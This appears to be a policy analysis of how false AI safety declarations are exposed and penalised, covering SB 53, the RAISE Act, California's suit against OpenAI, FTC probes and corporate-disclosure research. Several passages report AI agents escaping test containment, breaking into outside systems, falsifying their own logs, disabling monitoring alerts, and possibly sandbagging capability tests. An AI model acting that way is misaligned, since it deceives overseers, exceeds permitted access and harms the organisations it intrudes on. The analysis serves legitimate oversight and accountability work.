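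KQED gives the further reason that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is questionable, because the exclusion applies to deception during a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. If the agents faked their logs to evade OpenAI's monitoring, a lawyer could argue that this was reportable deception. The state would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which would be hard. Snow testified before METR published its finding about the logs.

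OpenAI, which had opposed the law, has since asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Even under a stricter definition, the public would not see the report. However, the state could pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records, which no law required. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the Assembly hearing that the company searched about 141,000 logs and found three cases in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations. The model had been told that the test environment had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding with a vendor. Anthropic halted the tests and notified the organisations. The evidence was already in its logs, but until it searched them,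 Anthropic could not have truthfully declared whether it had had such incidents.

KQED pointed out in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed containment failures. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

A failure comes to light through its victims only if it has victims and they notice. According to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website only months later. In another case described in the complaint, a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems, so nobody outside the company had a break-in to report.

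### What subpoenas produced

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. It lets an investigator demand records that a company would rather keep private, which a reader or a victim can't do. Rob Bonta, California's Attorney General, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026 and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November, alleging among other things that it had misled the public about safety.

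In its complaint, the state says its subpoenas produced only some public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications about selected incidents. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Smalley (2026) reports the same allegations in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing, which no outsider could have worked out. The number is alarming but hard to interpret without the details that the state says it could not get, because it could refer to anything from brief departures from instructions to break-ins. Lindsay had told legislators in August that "loss of control" has both technical and legal meanings, and that whether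 an event qualifies depends on factors such as whether humans could still contain the model.

OpenAI rejects the state's account of its behaviour. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He cited the detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from instructions. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and would continue to.

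Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, given what Anthropic and Meta found, but other companies' failures have no bearing on whether OpenAI's assurances were true. The two sides also seem to mean different things by openness. OpenAI has published a good deal about an embarrassing event, including the work of outside researchers, but it chose which questions to address, and the state complains that it could not get answers to the questions it asked.

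A judge may have to decide what OpenAI must hand over. For now, the state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard legal phrase for claims a party believes but has not yet proved. The lawsuit should give the state more ways to demand documents and question witnesses under oath.

Investigators also need the records to still exist. In August the 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including any internal concerns or recommendations about safeguards for testing, and warned of court penalties if it did not. They also demanded that nobody at the company be punished for whistleblowing. The letter did not obtain any documents, but it made it much riskier to delete any warning about the test environment that already existed.

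Subpoenas are slow, and someone needs a reason to issue them. Bonta opened his investigation after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI learned of the attack after Hugging Face detected it. If Hugging Face's security team had missed the intrusion, California might have had no investigation and no count of 80 incidents. The state had declarations to check in the meantime, but as Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing, it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

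### Falsehoods that nobody would catch

The table takes five invented declarations, all of them false, and sets out who could expose each one.

| False declaration | Readers | Employees | Victims | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We publish a risk tier for every model" | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Our test environment is isolated" | No | If they know of a gap | If an agent gets out and they notice | If they have a reason to look |
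| "We report every test we ran" | Rarely | If they took part | No | If records survive |
| "We had no loss of control this quarter" | No | If they saw it | Only if it affected outsiders | If they know to ask |
| "The model cannot do this", which the company sincerely believes | No | No | After the harm | Probably not |

A developer can hide an unfavourable test with little risk. Suppose it tests a safeguard ten times, gets two bad results and publishes the other eight. Every number in the system card is correct, no outsider has been harmed, and perhaps four people know about the missing runs. They may not think of the omission as a lie, particularly if a manager has told them the setup was faulty. An investigator could find the two results in the company's records, but would need a reason to suspect they existed.

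A company also takes little risk in concealing an incident that stays inside the company. A cautious lawyer can usually find a reason not to report it to the state. The employees who know about it often have a reason to stay quiet, because they would have to explain why they didn't prevent it.

Sincere mistakes are harder still to expose. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, its developer may declare in good faith that the model lacks them. Employees then have no secret to reveal, and a subpoena would produce test results that support the declaration. Outsiders might discover the truth by running better tests on a released model, but they can't test a model that the company uses only internally.

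The records may also be wrong. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of their own logs. In October, according to Bonta, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An investigator who obtained every surviving log from such a system could still wrongly conclude that nothing had happened. The executive who signs the company's next declaration could make the same mistake.

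## Penalties for false statements

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts a false statement that was "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who relies on logs that an AI agent has falsified can therefore sign a false safety declaration without breaking the law. Even without the exemption, the fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size. Older laws against deceiving consumers and overcharging the government can cost a company far more.

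### What counts as a false statement

Under SB 53, no frontier developer, whatever its revenue, may make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented and is complying with its safety framework. New York and Illinois have copied both prohibitions almost word for word.

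The prohibitions cover statements made anywhere, including blog posts and interviews as well as system cards. According to the National Law Review, New York's RAISE Act originally covered only false statements that a developer "knowingly" made in documents produced under the Act, but it expressly included omissions. The 2026 amendments replaced this with California's wording. New York's Attorney General no longer has to prove that a developer knew its statement was false, but can no longer cite an explicit ban on omissions.

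Under the three state laws, a false statement is a violation only if it concerns catastrophic risk or the developer's framework. A developer that lied about how often its model gives wrong medical advice would not break any of them. An assurance that a test environment is secure is harder to classify. A prosecutor could argue that containing a model that is good at hacking is part of managing catastrophic risk. The developer could answer that the test never threatened 50 people or $1 billion worth of property.

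A true statement can still be misleading. Suppose again that a developer tests a safeguard ten times and leaves out two bad results. If it writes that the safeguard held in every test, it has made a false statement. If it writes that the safeguard held in eight tests, the statement is true, but readers will assume there were only eight. If it writes nothing about the safeguard, it has made no statement, although it may have broken its separate duty to summarise its risk assessments.

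None of the three laws defines "materially". In other areas of law, a false statement is usually material if it could change the decision of someone relying on it. For example, OpenAI reported that testers had spent 3,526 hours attacking one of its safeguards. If the real figure were 3,400, nobody's decision would change, but if it were 500, it would matter to anyone judging how thorough the tests were. Courts will also have to decide whose decision counts, because a missing test might alarm a security specialist but mean nothing to an ordinary customer.

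The exception covers only statements that are both sincere and reasonable. Suppose three developers each declare that they had no loss-of-control incidents last quarter, and all three are wrong.

- The first knew about an incident. It was not sincere, so the exception doesn't protect it.
- The second believed its declaration but never searched its logs. It was sincere, but a court could well find that it was unreasonable to make the claim without looking.
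- The third searched its logs carefully, but an AI agent had falsified them. It was sincere and probably reasonable, so it would owe nothing.

This treats the three cases sensibly, because the exception gives developers a reason to check before they sign and doesn't punish them for errors that careful checking would have missed. But as more developers learn that agents can alter logs, it will become less reasonable to rely on logs that an agent could have accessed.

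SB 53 doesn't specify who has to prove good faith. California courts usually require the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, so a developer would probably have to show how it reached its conclusion, which would bring its test records into court.

### Who can sue, and for how much

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) and SB 315 (Illinois) | EU AI Act, for general-purpose models |
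|---|---|---|---|
| False statements covered | Any statement about catastrophic risk, its management or the framework | The same | Answers to the European Commission's formal requests; other false documents if they breach a duty under the Act |
| State of mind | No violation if sincere and reasonable | The same | Intent or negligence |
| Who acts | Attorney General, in court | Attorney General, in court | European Commission; the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine |
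| Maximum | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines in all three states apply only to large frontier developers. The laws also forbid a start-up with a powerful model and $400 million in revenue from lying about catastrophic risk, but they set no fine if it does. The EU can fine smaller companies too, with a maximum of €15 million when 3 per cent of turnover would be less than that.

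Customers and competitors can't sue under the state laws. SB 53 reserves the penalty for the Attorney General, and New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, expressly rules out private lawsuits, as does the Illinois law. So if the Attorney General lacks the staff or evidence to bring a case, nobody else can. New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would help with the evidence by requiring large developers to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would also report whether the company's statements to the public and to officials were inconsistent with the verifier's findings.

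None of the state laws explains how to count violations. Suppose a developer publishes the same false sentence in a system card, a blog post and a letter to a state agency. In California, a court could treat this as one violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, or as three, with a maximum of $3 million. In New York, the maximum for three violations would be $7 million if the second and third count as "subsequent", but a court might apply that word only to violations that follow an earlier judgment. A developer can also breach two duties at once if it ignores its framework and then declares that it followed it, because it has both failed to comply and made a false statement about complying.

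California legislators cut the maximum penalty in their bill from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception and dropped the independent audits "to address opposition concerns", according to a September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*. Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it. New York made a similar cut, from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

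The effect of the cut depends on the size of the company. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold, takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a lie is worth 1 per cent of that, or $96,000, and the chance of exposure is one in ten, a fine of $960,000 is enough to cancel the gain. California's maximum is about right for the smallest company it applies to. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the corresponding fine is $129 million, so the original $10 million would also have been far too low. The dropped audits were probably a greater loss, because they would have raised the chance of exposure for companies of every size.

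A penalty that grows with the company avoids this problem. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set fines of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and up to 30 per cent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the first fine could have reached $100 million. But those fines applied only when a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so a false statement alone would not have triggered them.

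Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion for giving the European Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. "Incomplete" should cover the two missing tests, provided the Commission asked for all the tests. The article doesn't apply to a false blog post as such. Fines must also be proportionate, so the Commission would probably set most of them far below the maximum.

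New York and Illinois have a second, smaller penalty for false information in a large developer's disclosure statement on its ownership and contacts. Under the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), an office in the Department of Financial Services can charge $1,000 for each day that a company "fails to correct false information" in this statement. The Illinois General Assembly adopted the same amount. The agencies must hold a hearing but don't have to go to court, and there is no exception for good faith. It is therefore procedurally easier to penalise a wrong office address than a false claim about biological weapons. The daily charge is a good idea, but it should apply to safety declarations, since a developer that discovers an error in one has no comparable reason to correct it quickly.

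### California's suit against OpenAI

California's first big case against a frontier developer relies mainly on older law. The California Attorney General sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court in November 2026, after the Hugging Face hack. The complaint's heading cites section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code, known as the Unfair Competition Law, and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. It does not cite SB 53.

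SB 53 could still be relevant. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another law. The complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were part of the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow, the allegation would also describe a violation of SB 53. SB 53 allows for both kinds of claim because its duties are cumulative with those in other laws.

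The older law requires the state to prove less. A statement is fraudulent under section 17200 if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to connect it to a catastrophe, prove that the company knew it was false or find a customer who relied on it. The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release that announced the suit, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards. Proof of that will strengthen the case and may increase the penalty, but the state doesn't need it to show that OpenAI misled the public.

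The maximum penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, so it takes 400 violations to reach SB 53's maximum for one. Courts can count far more than that. In a case over pelvic implants, a California trial judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each of more than 270,000 violations, mostly by counting its deceptive communications. An appeals court upheld $302 million of the total in 2022. If a court counted every Californian who saw a false assurance on OpenAI's website as a separate violation, the penalty could be very large, though judges have wide discretion over the amount.

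The state is also asking for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. An injunction could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which would probably matter more to the company than a few million dollars. The nuisance claim also supports this request. It concerns danger to the public and doesn't require a false statement, so the state could lose its argument about OpenAI's assurances and still obtain an order about the company's test environments.

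OpenAI has complained publicly that the suit seems to single it out, but in court it will need to defend its wording. It could argue that it never promised what the state claims, or that ordinary customers don't read a description of a research environment as a promise to them. The second argument points to a limit of consumer law, which can't cover a confidential report to the Office of Emergency Services because consumers never see it and so can't be deceived by it. The false-statement clause in SB 53 is therefore still needed for declarations that go only to the state.

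### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on deceptive practices across the United States. In mid-October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation began that summer, and the agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received such demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

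The FTC has long held that a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. A company can break this rule even if the claim turns out to be true. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. The agency alleged that the tool was only 53 per cent accurate on general text in independent tests, and it ordered the company to have reliable evidence for any such claim in future. Under the same rule, the FTC could ask what evidence a frontier developer had when it called a model safe, and wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

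The FTC's main weakness is its limited power to make companies pay. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision reduced its power to recover what customers lost. It typically obtains an order that lasts 20 years, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. A developer may therefore face little beyond legal fees and bad publicity until it makes a second false declaration, which could be very expensive.

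### When defence suppliers graded themselves

The US government has a longer record with unverified declarations about computer security. Since late 2020, Pentagon rules have required suppliers that handle sensitive but unclassified information to grade themselves against 110 security requirements and file the score. A supplier starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The rules set no minimum score, but a supplier that wanted to look reliable had a reason to overstate its score.

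In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a subpoena. In March 2025 the Justice Department announced that the company had agreed to pay $4.6 million and had accepted responsibility for these facts. An error of 246 points is unlikely to be honest, but even if the first score was a mistake, the company left it in place for eleven months after being told it was wrong.

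The settlement was under the False Claims Act, a law from the Civil War that penalises people who knowingly make false claims for government money. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake or ordinary carelessness. In this respect the Act is more lenient than SB 53, which a sincere but unreasonable statement violates. The Act's penalties are much heavier, at three times the government's loss plus roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim.

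The False Claims Act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the proceeds. The MORSECORP case began with such a lawsuit, and the whistleblower received $851,000. SB 53 gives employees in covered jobs some protection from retaliation if they expose a false system card, but no reward.

A score can also be false because it describes the wrong system. The Justice Department alleged that Georgia Tech had reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computing environment, where none of the sensitive work took place. The university's research corporation paid $875,000 in 2025 to settle the case, without a finding of liability. An AI developer would make the same kind of false declaration if it tested one version of a model and let its staff use another.

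The False Claims Act could apply to AI developers when they sell to the federal government. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. If a developer won payments under such a contract with a false safety declaration, it could in theory owe three times the government's loss. But the government would have to prove that the declaration was material, meaning that it mattered to the decision to pay. The Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that paying a supplier in full while knowing it has broken a requirement is very strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. An agency that collects declarations and never acts on them may therefore weaken its case when one turns out to be false.

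Even with these penalties, the Pentagon decided it could not rely on self-reported scores for its more sensitive contracts. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) began appearing in new contracts on 10 November 2025. In the first phase, most suppliers could still assess themselves. In the second phase, scheduled for 10 November 2026, many suppliers of sensitive work would need a certificate from an accredited outside assessor before winning a contract. Suppliers with less sensitive information can continue to assess themselves. A regulator might want a similar division for AI, accepting declarations for lower risks and requiring a check beforehand for higher ones.

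CMMC still requires declarations alongside outside assessments. An assessment lasts three years, and in each of those years a senior official at the supplier has to affirm that the company still meets the requirements, somewhat as executives certify a company's accounts. The assessment reduces the chance that the first score is false, and the False Claims Act gives the official a reason not to sign carelessly afterwards. The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 and allowed seven years before outside certificates became a general condition. Illinois has allowed less than two years to find auditors for frontier AI, although it needs them for only a handful of companies.

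The US government no longer requires security declarations from all companies that sell ordinary software to federal agencies. From 2024, the chief executive or an authorised employee of each company had to sign a form declaring that it followed secure development practices, and a deliberate lie could be a crime. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to move towards collecting evidence with the forms and having the federal cybersecurity agency check it. President Trump cancelled that plan in June. In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew the requirement to collect the forms, arguing that it had put compliance ahead of real security. Agencies may still ask for the form.

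The budget office had a point, because a form that thousands of companies sign and almost nobody checks may change very little. But the government dropped the form before trying the checks, so the episode doesn't show whether verified declarations would have been worth their cost. Dropping the form also deprived prosecutors of a specific statement that they could have used after a breach if it proved false.

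### Do penalties make companies say less?

One objection to the false-statement clause, raised in the LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that the threat of a penalty gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk, especially when their view differs from the prevailing one. A company that stays silent can't make a false statement. If an executive privately thinks the next model could be very dangerous, a cautious lawyer may advise against mentioning it in an interview.

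The objection is weak for compulsory documents. SB 53 sets the same maximum fine for leaving out a required document as for lying in one. Keeping quiet did not help defence suppliers either, because a company without a score on file was ineligible for contracts that required one.

Voluntary statements are different, because a developer can stay silent without penalty. Suppose that admitting a flaw in a model would earn a developer $200,000 worth of goodwill, but there is a 5 per cent chance that a court would find the admission misleading. If the maximum fine is $1 million, the expected fine is at most $50,000, so the developer still has a reason to speak. If the fine is $1 billion, the expected fine rises to $50 million, and the developer is better off saying nothing. A $1 million maximum is therefore too low to discourage a large developer from making voluntary statements, for the same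 reason that it is too low to discourage lying.

The good-faith exception reduces this problem by protecting sincere and reasonable warnings even if the danger never appears. But it protects a company only after an investigation and perhaps a trial, and lawyers tend to advise against statements that could lead to either. Instead of staying silent, some companies would describe only what their tests showed. Such caution loses less information than it seems to if the tests were the only evidence, because the narrower statement is then also more honest.

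Legislators could keep most of the benefit by reserving the heaviest fines for false statements in required documents and for errors that a company discovers but doesn't correct. MORSECORP's position would have been much better if it had reported −142 in July 2022. A developer that knew it had, say, 30 days to correct a mistake without a fine would have less reason to say as little as possible. Interviews and essays about future risks could stay under ordinary consumer law, which applied to them before SB 53.

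## Evidence from corporate financial disclosure

An American company that sells shares to the public has as much reason to exaggerate its profits as a developer has to exaggerate the safety of its model. Investors still trade on its published figures without seeing its books, and they can do so with some confidence because the figures are subject to several checks. Congress added many of these checks in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom turned out to have faked their accounts.

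Public companies follow common accounting standards, so "revenue" means much the same in one report as in another. Under section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer certify in every quarterly and annual report that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Under section 906, executives who knowingly certify a false report face up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if they do so wilfully.

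Section 404 concerns internal controls, the routines that keep accounts accurate, such as matching the ledger to the bank statement every month. Under section 404(a), managers state each year whether these controls work. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, the company has a "material weakness" and can't call its controls effective. Under section 404(b), the company's outside auditor gives its own opinion on the controls. A regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspects the auditors and can fine or bar them.

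| Check on a company's accounts | Nearest equivalent for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Common accounting standards | None; each developer writes its own safety framework |
| Executives certify each report and risk prison | None in the state laws, which fine the company |
| Managers report on internal controls (404(a)) | The developer's statements that it follows its framework |
| An auditor reports on those controls (404(b)) | Illinois's yearly audit from 2028; the auditors promised in the White House accord |
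| A regulator inspects the auditors | California's planned registry of AI auditors |

### What a signature adds

In June 2002 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, ordered the executives of 947 large companies to swear that their latest accounts were accurate, in most cases by 14 August. If investors thought a sworn statement made accounts more believable, a company's share price should have risen when its statement arrived.

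Researchers disagree on whether requiring executives to certify their companies' financial statements affected share prices. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the market did not react to the certification deadline. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang and colleagues, 2006) found that companies gained value when their executives signed. Investors expected nearly all executives to sign, so prices may have moved earlier, making any effect hard to see.

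The effect on reporting is also hard to isolate, because certification was introduced along with the rest of the Act. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) studied earnings management before and after Sarbanes-Oxley. They found that companies came to rely less on accounting estimates to improve their reported profits and more on real decisions, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. The resulting accounts are accurate but may mislead investors about the company's prospects. Similarly, a developer whose executives had to certify its test results might stop distorting them but choose easier tests.

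The case of the hospital company HealthSouth shows how requiring executives to certify accounts can work and how it can fail. By his own account, its finance chief, Weston Smith, at first refused to certify false accounts in August 2002. He then signed, but went to prosecutors the following March. Richard Scrushy became the first chief executive tried under the Act. Five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty, but Scrushy argued that his subordinates had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Executives certify accounts only to their knowledge, which protects those who avoid finding out. Many companies therefore have lower-ranking managers sign for their own departments before the chief executive signs for the whole company. An AI developer could similarly require sign-off from the people who ran the tests, because they know which results are missing from the system card.

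### Companies whose managers report alone

More than half of the roughly 6,000 companies that report to the SEC don't need an auditor's report on their controls. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies whose shares held by outsiders are worth less than $75 million. Two years later it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. In 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with less than $100 million in revenue. Managers of exempt companies still report on their own controls, and an auditor still examines the accounts, but no outsider has to verify the managers' report.

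*Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) compares the growth in audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies from 2003 to 2014 to show what exempt companies saved. The researchers also estimated how often managers had declared weak controls effective. According to the law blog Free Writings (2018), they found that about 9.3 per cent of exempt companies that reported effective controls actually had ineffective ones, and that a control audit reduces this to 5.8 per cent. Both figures are estimates, since the researchers could only suspect a company of misreporting.

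The exemption saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014, but Ge and colleagues estimate that it lowered operating performance by $719 million, because companies did not repair weaknesses they hadn't disclosed. It also delayed a $935 million fall in share values. The delay harmed anyone who bought the shares at too high a price, but it benefited whoever sold to them, so it was not entirely a loss to society.

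Comparing the $388 million saved in audit fees with the $719 million in lost performance understates the saving, because fees are only part of the cost of an audit. The $388 million works out at $73,165 for each of 5,302 annual reports. (Free Writings describes the 5,302 as companies, but the arithmetic only works if they are annual reports.) In 2019 the SEC put the full cost of a control audit, including the company's own work, at $210,000 a year. At that price the exemption would have saved $1.1 billion, more than the lost performance. The SEC's estimate was for a different group of companies, so this isn't conclusive, but the exemption may have been worth its cost for the smallest firms. GAO similarly found that larger companies pay more to comply with the Act, but that smaller ones face a higher cost relative to their size.

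Recent averages suggest that managers who report alone are often frank. These averages come from the SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026), a proposal to widen the exemption. The figures for controls cover 2021 to 2024. Those for corrections of material errors cover 2021 to 2023 and exclude newly listed companies with special exemptions.

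| Public float | Auditor reports on controls? | Managers admit ineffective controls | Company later corrects a material error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $700 million or more | Yes | 5.2% | 1.6% |
| $75 million to $700 million | Mostly | 15.7% | 4.8% |
| Under $75 million, and some low-revenue companies | No | 41.8% | 5.4% |

Small companies often can't afford enough qualified accountants, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of an audit. It does show that two in five managers in the unaudited group admitted a failing that no outsider had to confirm. Many then didn't fix it. Of the unaudited companies that reported weak controls in 2024, 69 per cent had reported them for four years in a row, compared with 11 per cent of the largest companies. Honest disclosure doesn't fix a problem if the recipient never asks for a fix. A developer could likewise admit in one system card after another that its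 models are hard to monitor, without making them any easier to monitor.

The SEC found only two cases in which a company's managers and its auditor disagreed about the company's controls. Managers usually learn what the auditor has found before they publish their own report, so the auditor can improve that report without contradicting it in public. Finding few disagreements therefore doesn't show that the auditor adds nothing.

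Early evidence favoured the control audit. The Journal of Accountancy reports that in 2006 restatements (corrections of past accounts) fell by 14 per cent among companies that had implemented section 404 and rose by 40 per cent among those not yet required to. But the second group was smaller and weaker, and its managers had not begun to report on their controls either, so the audit may not explain all of the difference. *Material weakness disclosures and restatements* found that a disclosed weakness was a better warning of unreliable accounts at companies whose auditors had examined the controls.

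Later studies are less favourable to control audits. *Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* (2017) looked at companies worth less than $150 million. Once managers at exempt companies had to report under 404(a), the likelihood of material misstatements fell further at those companies than at small companies with a control audit. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, in *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers from the Internal Control Audit*, compared companies just below the revenue limit for the 2020 exemption with companies just above it, before and after the change, and found no evidence that controls or accounts got worse. This is better evidence than the 2006 figures because the two groups are more alike. However, a newly exempt company still has the controls that its auditor approved, and they may take years to weaken.

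At all these companies, an auditor also checked the accounts themselves, executives risked prison, and a regulator could punish both auditors and executives. The studies measure what one more check adds to that system. They can't show how reliable a company would be without any of these checks, which is closer to a frontier developer's position.

### Weaknesses that audited companies did not report

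In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) examined companies that had restated their accounts because of errors caused by weak controls. Only 32.4 per cent of these companies had reported a material weakness in the control reports filed with their original accounts, and the share was falling. The rest had called their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed.

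The two-thirds figure doesn't contradict the 5.8 per cent that Ge and colleagues estimated. Their estimate covers all companies that declared effective controls and had them audited, whereas Rice and Weber studied only companies whose accounts had gone wrong. If an auditor finds a weakness early and the company repairs it, the company doesn't restate its accounts and so doesn't enter Rice and Weber's sample. Two-thirds is therefore not the failure rate of control audits in general, but it does mean that the reports usually gave no warning in the cases where investors most needed one.

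Incentives seem to have played a part in which companies stayed silent about their weaknesses. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if their auditor had put in more effort, or if they had recently changed their managers or their auditor, since a new auditor doesn't have to explain why it missed the weakness the year before.

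Companies may also have learned that honesty was risky. Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu later studied 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Only 134 had reported control weaknesses before they announced the restatement, according to Global Compliance News (2015). Companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalized than those that hadn't, presumably because their managers couldn't plausibly claim ignorance. Rice, Weber and Wu call for stricter enforcement, but concede in a release from the American Accounting Association that control reporting "involves a high degree of judgment", which makes it hard to prove that a report was false.

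AI regulators could easily repeat this mistake by penalising developers more harshly when they self-report. Candour already hurts developers, since most of the evidence against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex came from its own system card.

### How much fraud stays hidden

Studies of exposed frauds can't show how many others stayed hidden. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimated that number using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, which had audited Enron and about a fifth of large American public companies. After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors looked for similar frauds at those companies.

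The study covers 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. Dyck and colleagues counted frauds and accounting violations that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Their figures imply that about 14 per cent of the Andersen clients had to restate earlier accounts for reasons beyond clerical error, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. If both groups had misstated their accounts equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every case among the Andersen clients, then normal scrutiny caught about a third:

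share detected = 4.9% / 14.4% = 0.34

The estimate based on securities frauds exposed by auditors was similar, at 0.29, but it came from only 21 cases. Combining the two measures, Dyck and colleagues estimate that one-third of corporate fraud is detected, with a plausible range of 24 to 45 per cent. Exposed cases of alleged securities fraud involved 3.4 per cent of large companies in an average year, so the true figure would be about 10 per cent. They estimate the annual cost at 1.6 per cent of the value of all public companies, or $830 billion in 2021.

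The estimate holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies beforehand. Dyck and colleagues checked this with eight measures and found no sign that the clients were worse. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, and the difference largely disappeared. If the scrutiny missed some frauds at Andersen's clients, the true amount of hidden fraud is larger than estimated. But a nervous new auditor may have demanded corrections that a calmer one would have considered unnecessary, which would inflate the estimate. The cases were also only alleged frauds, because companies nearly always settle before a court decides whether anyone intended to deceive.

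Nearly all the frauds in the main comparison began before Sarbanes-Oxley. The companies had common accounting standards and outside auditors, but there were no control reports and no public regulator of auditors. The one-in-three finding therefore applies to an older and weaker system. No comparable collapse has occurred since then to show how much the Act improved that system.

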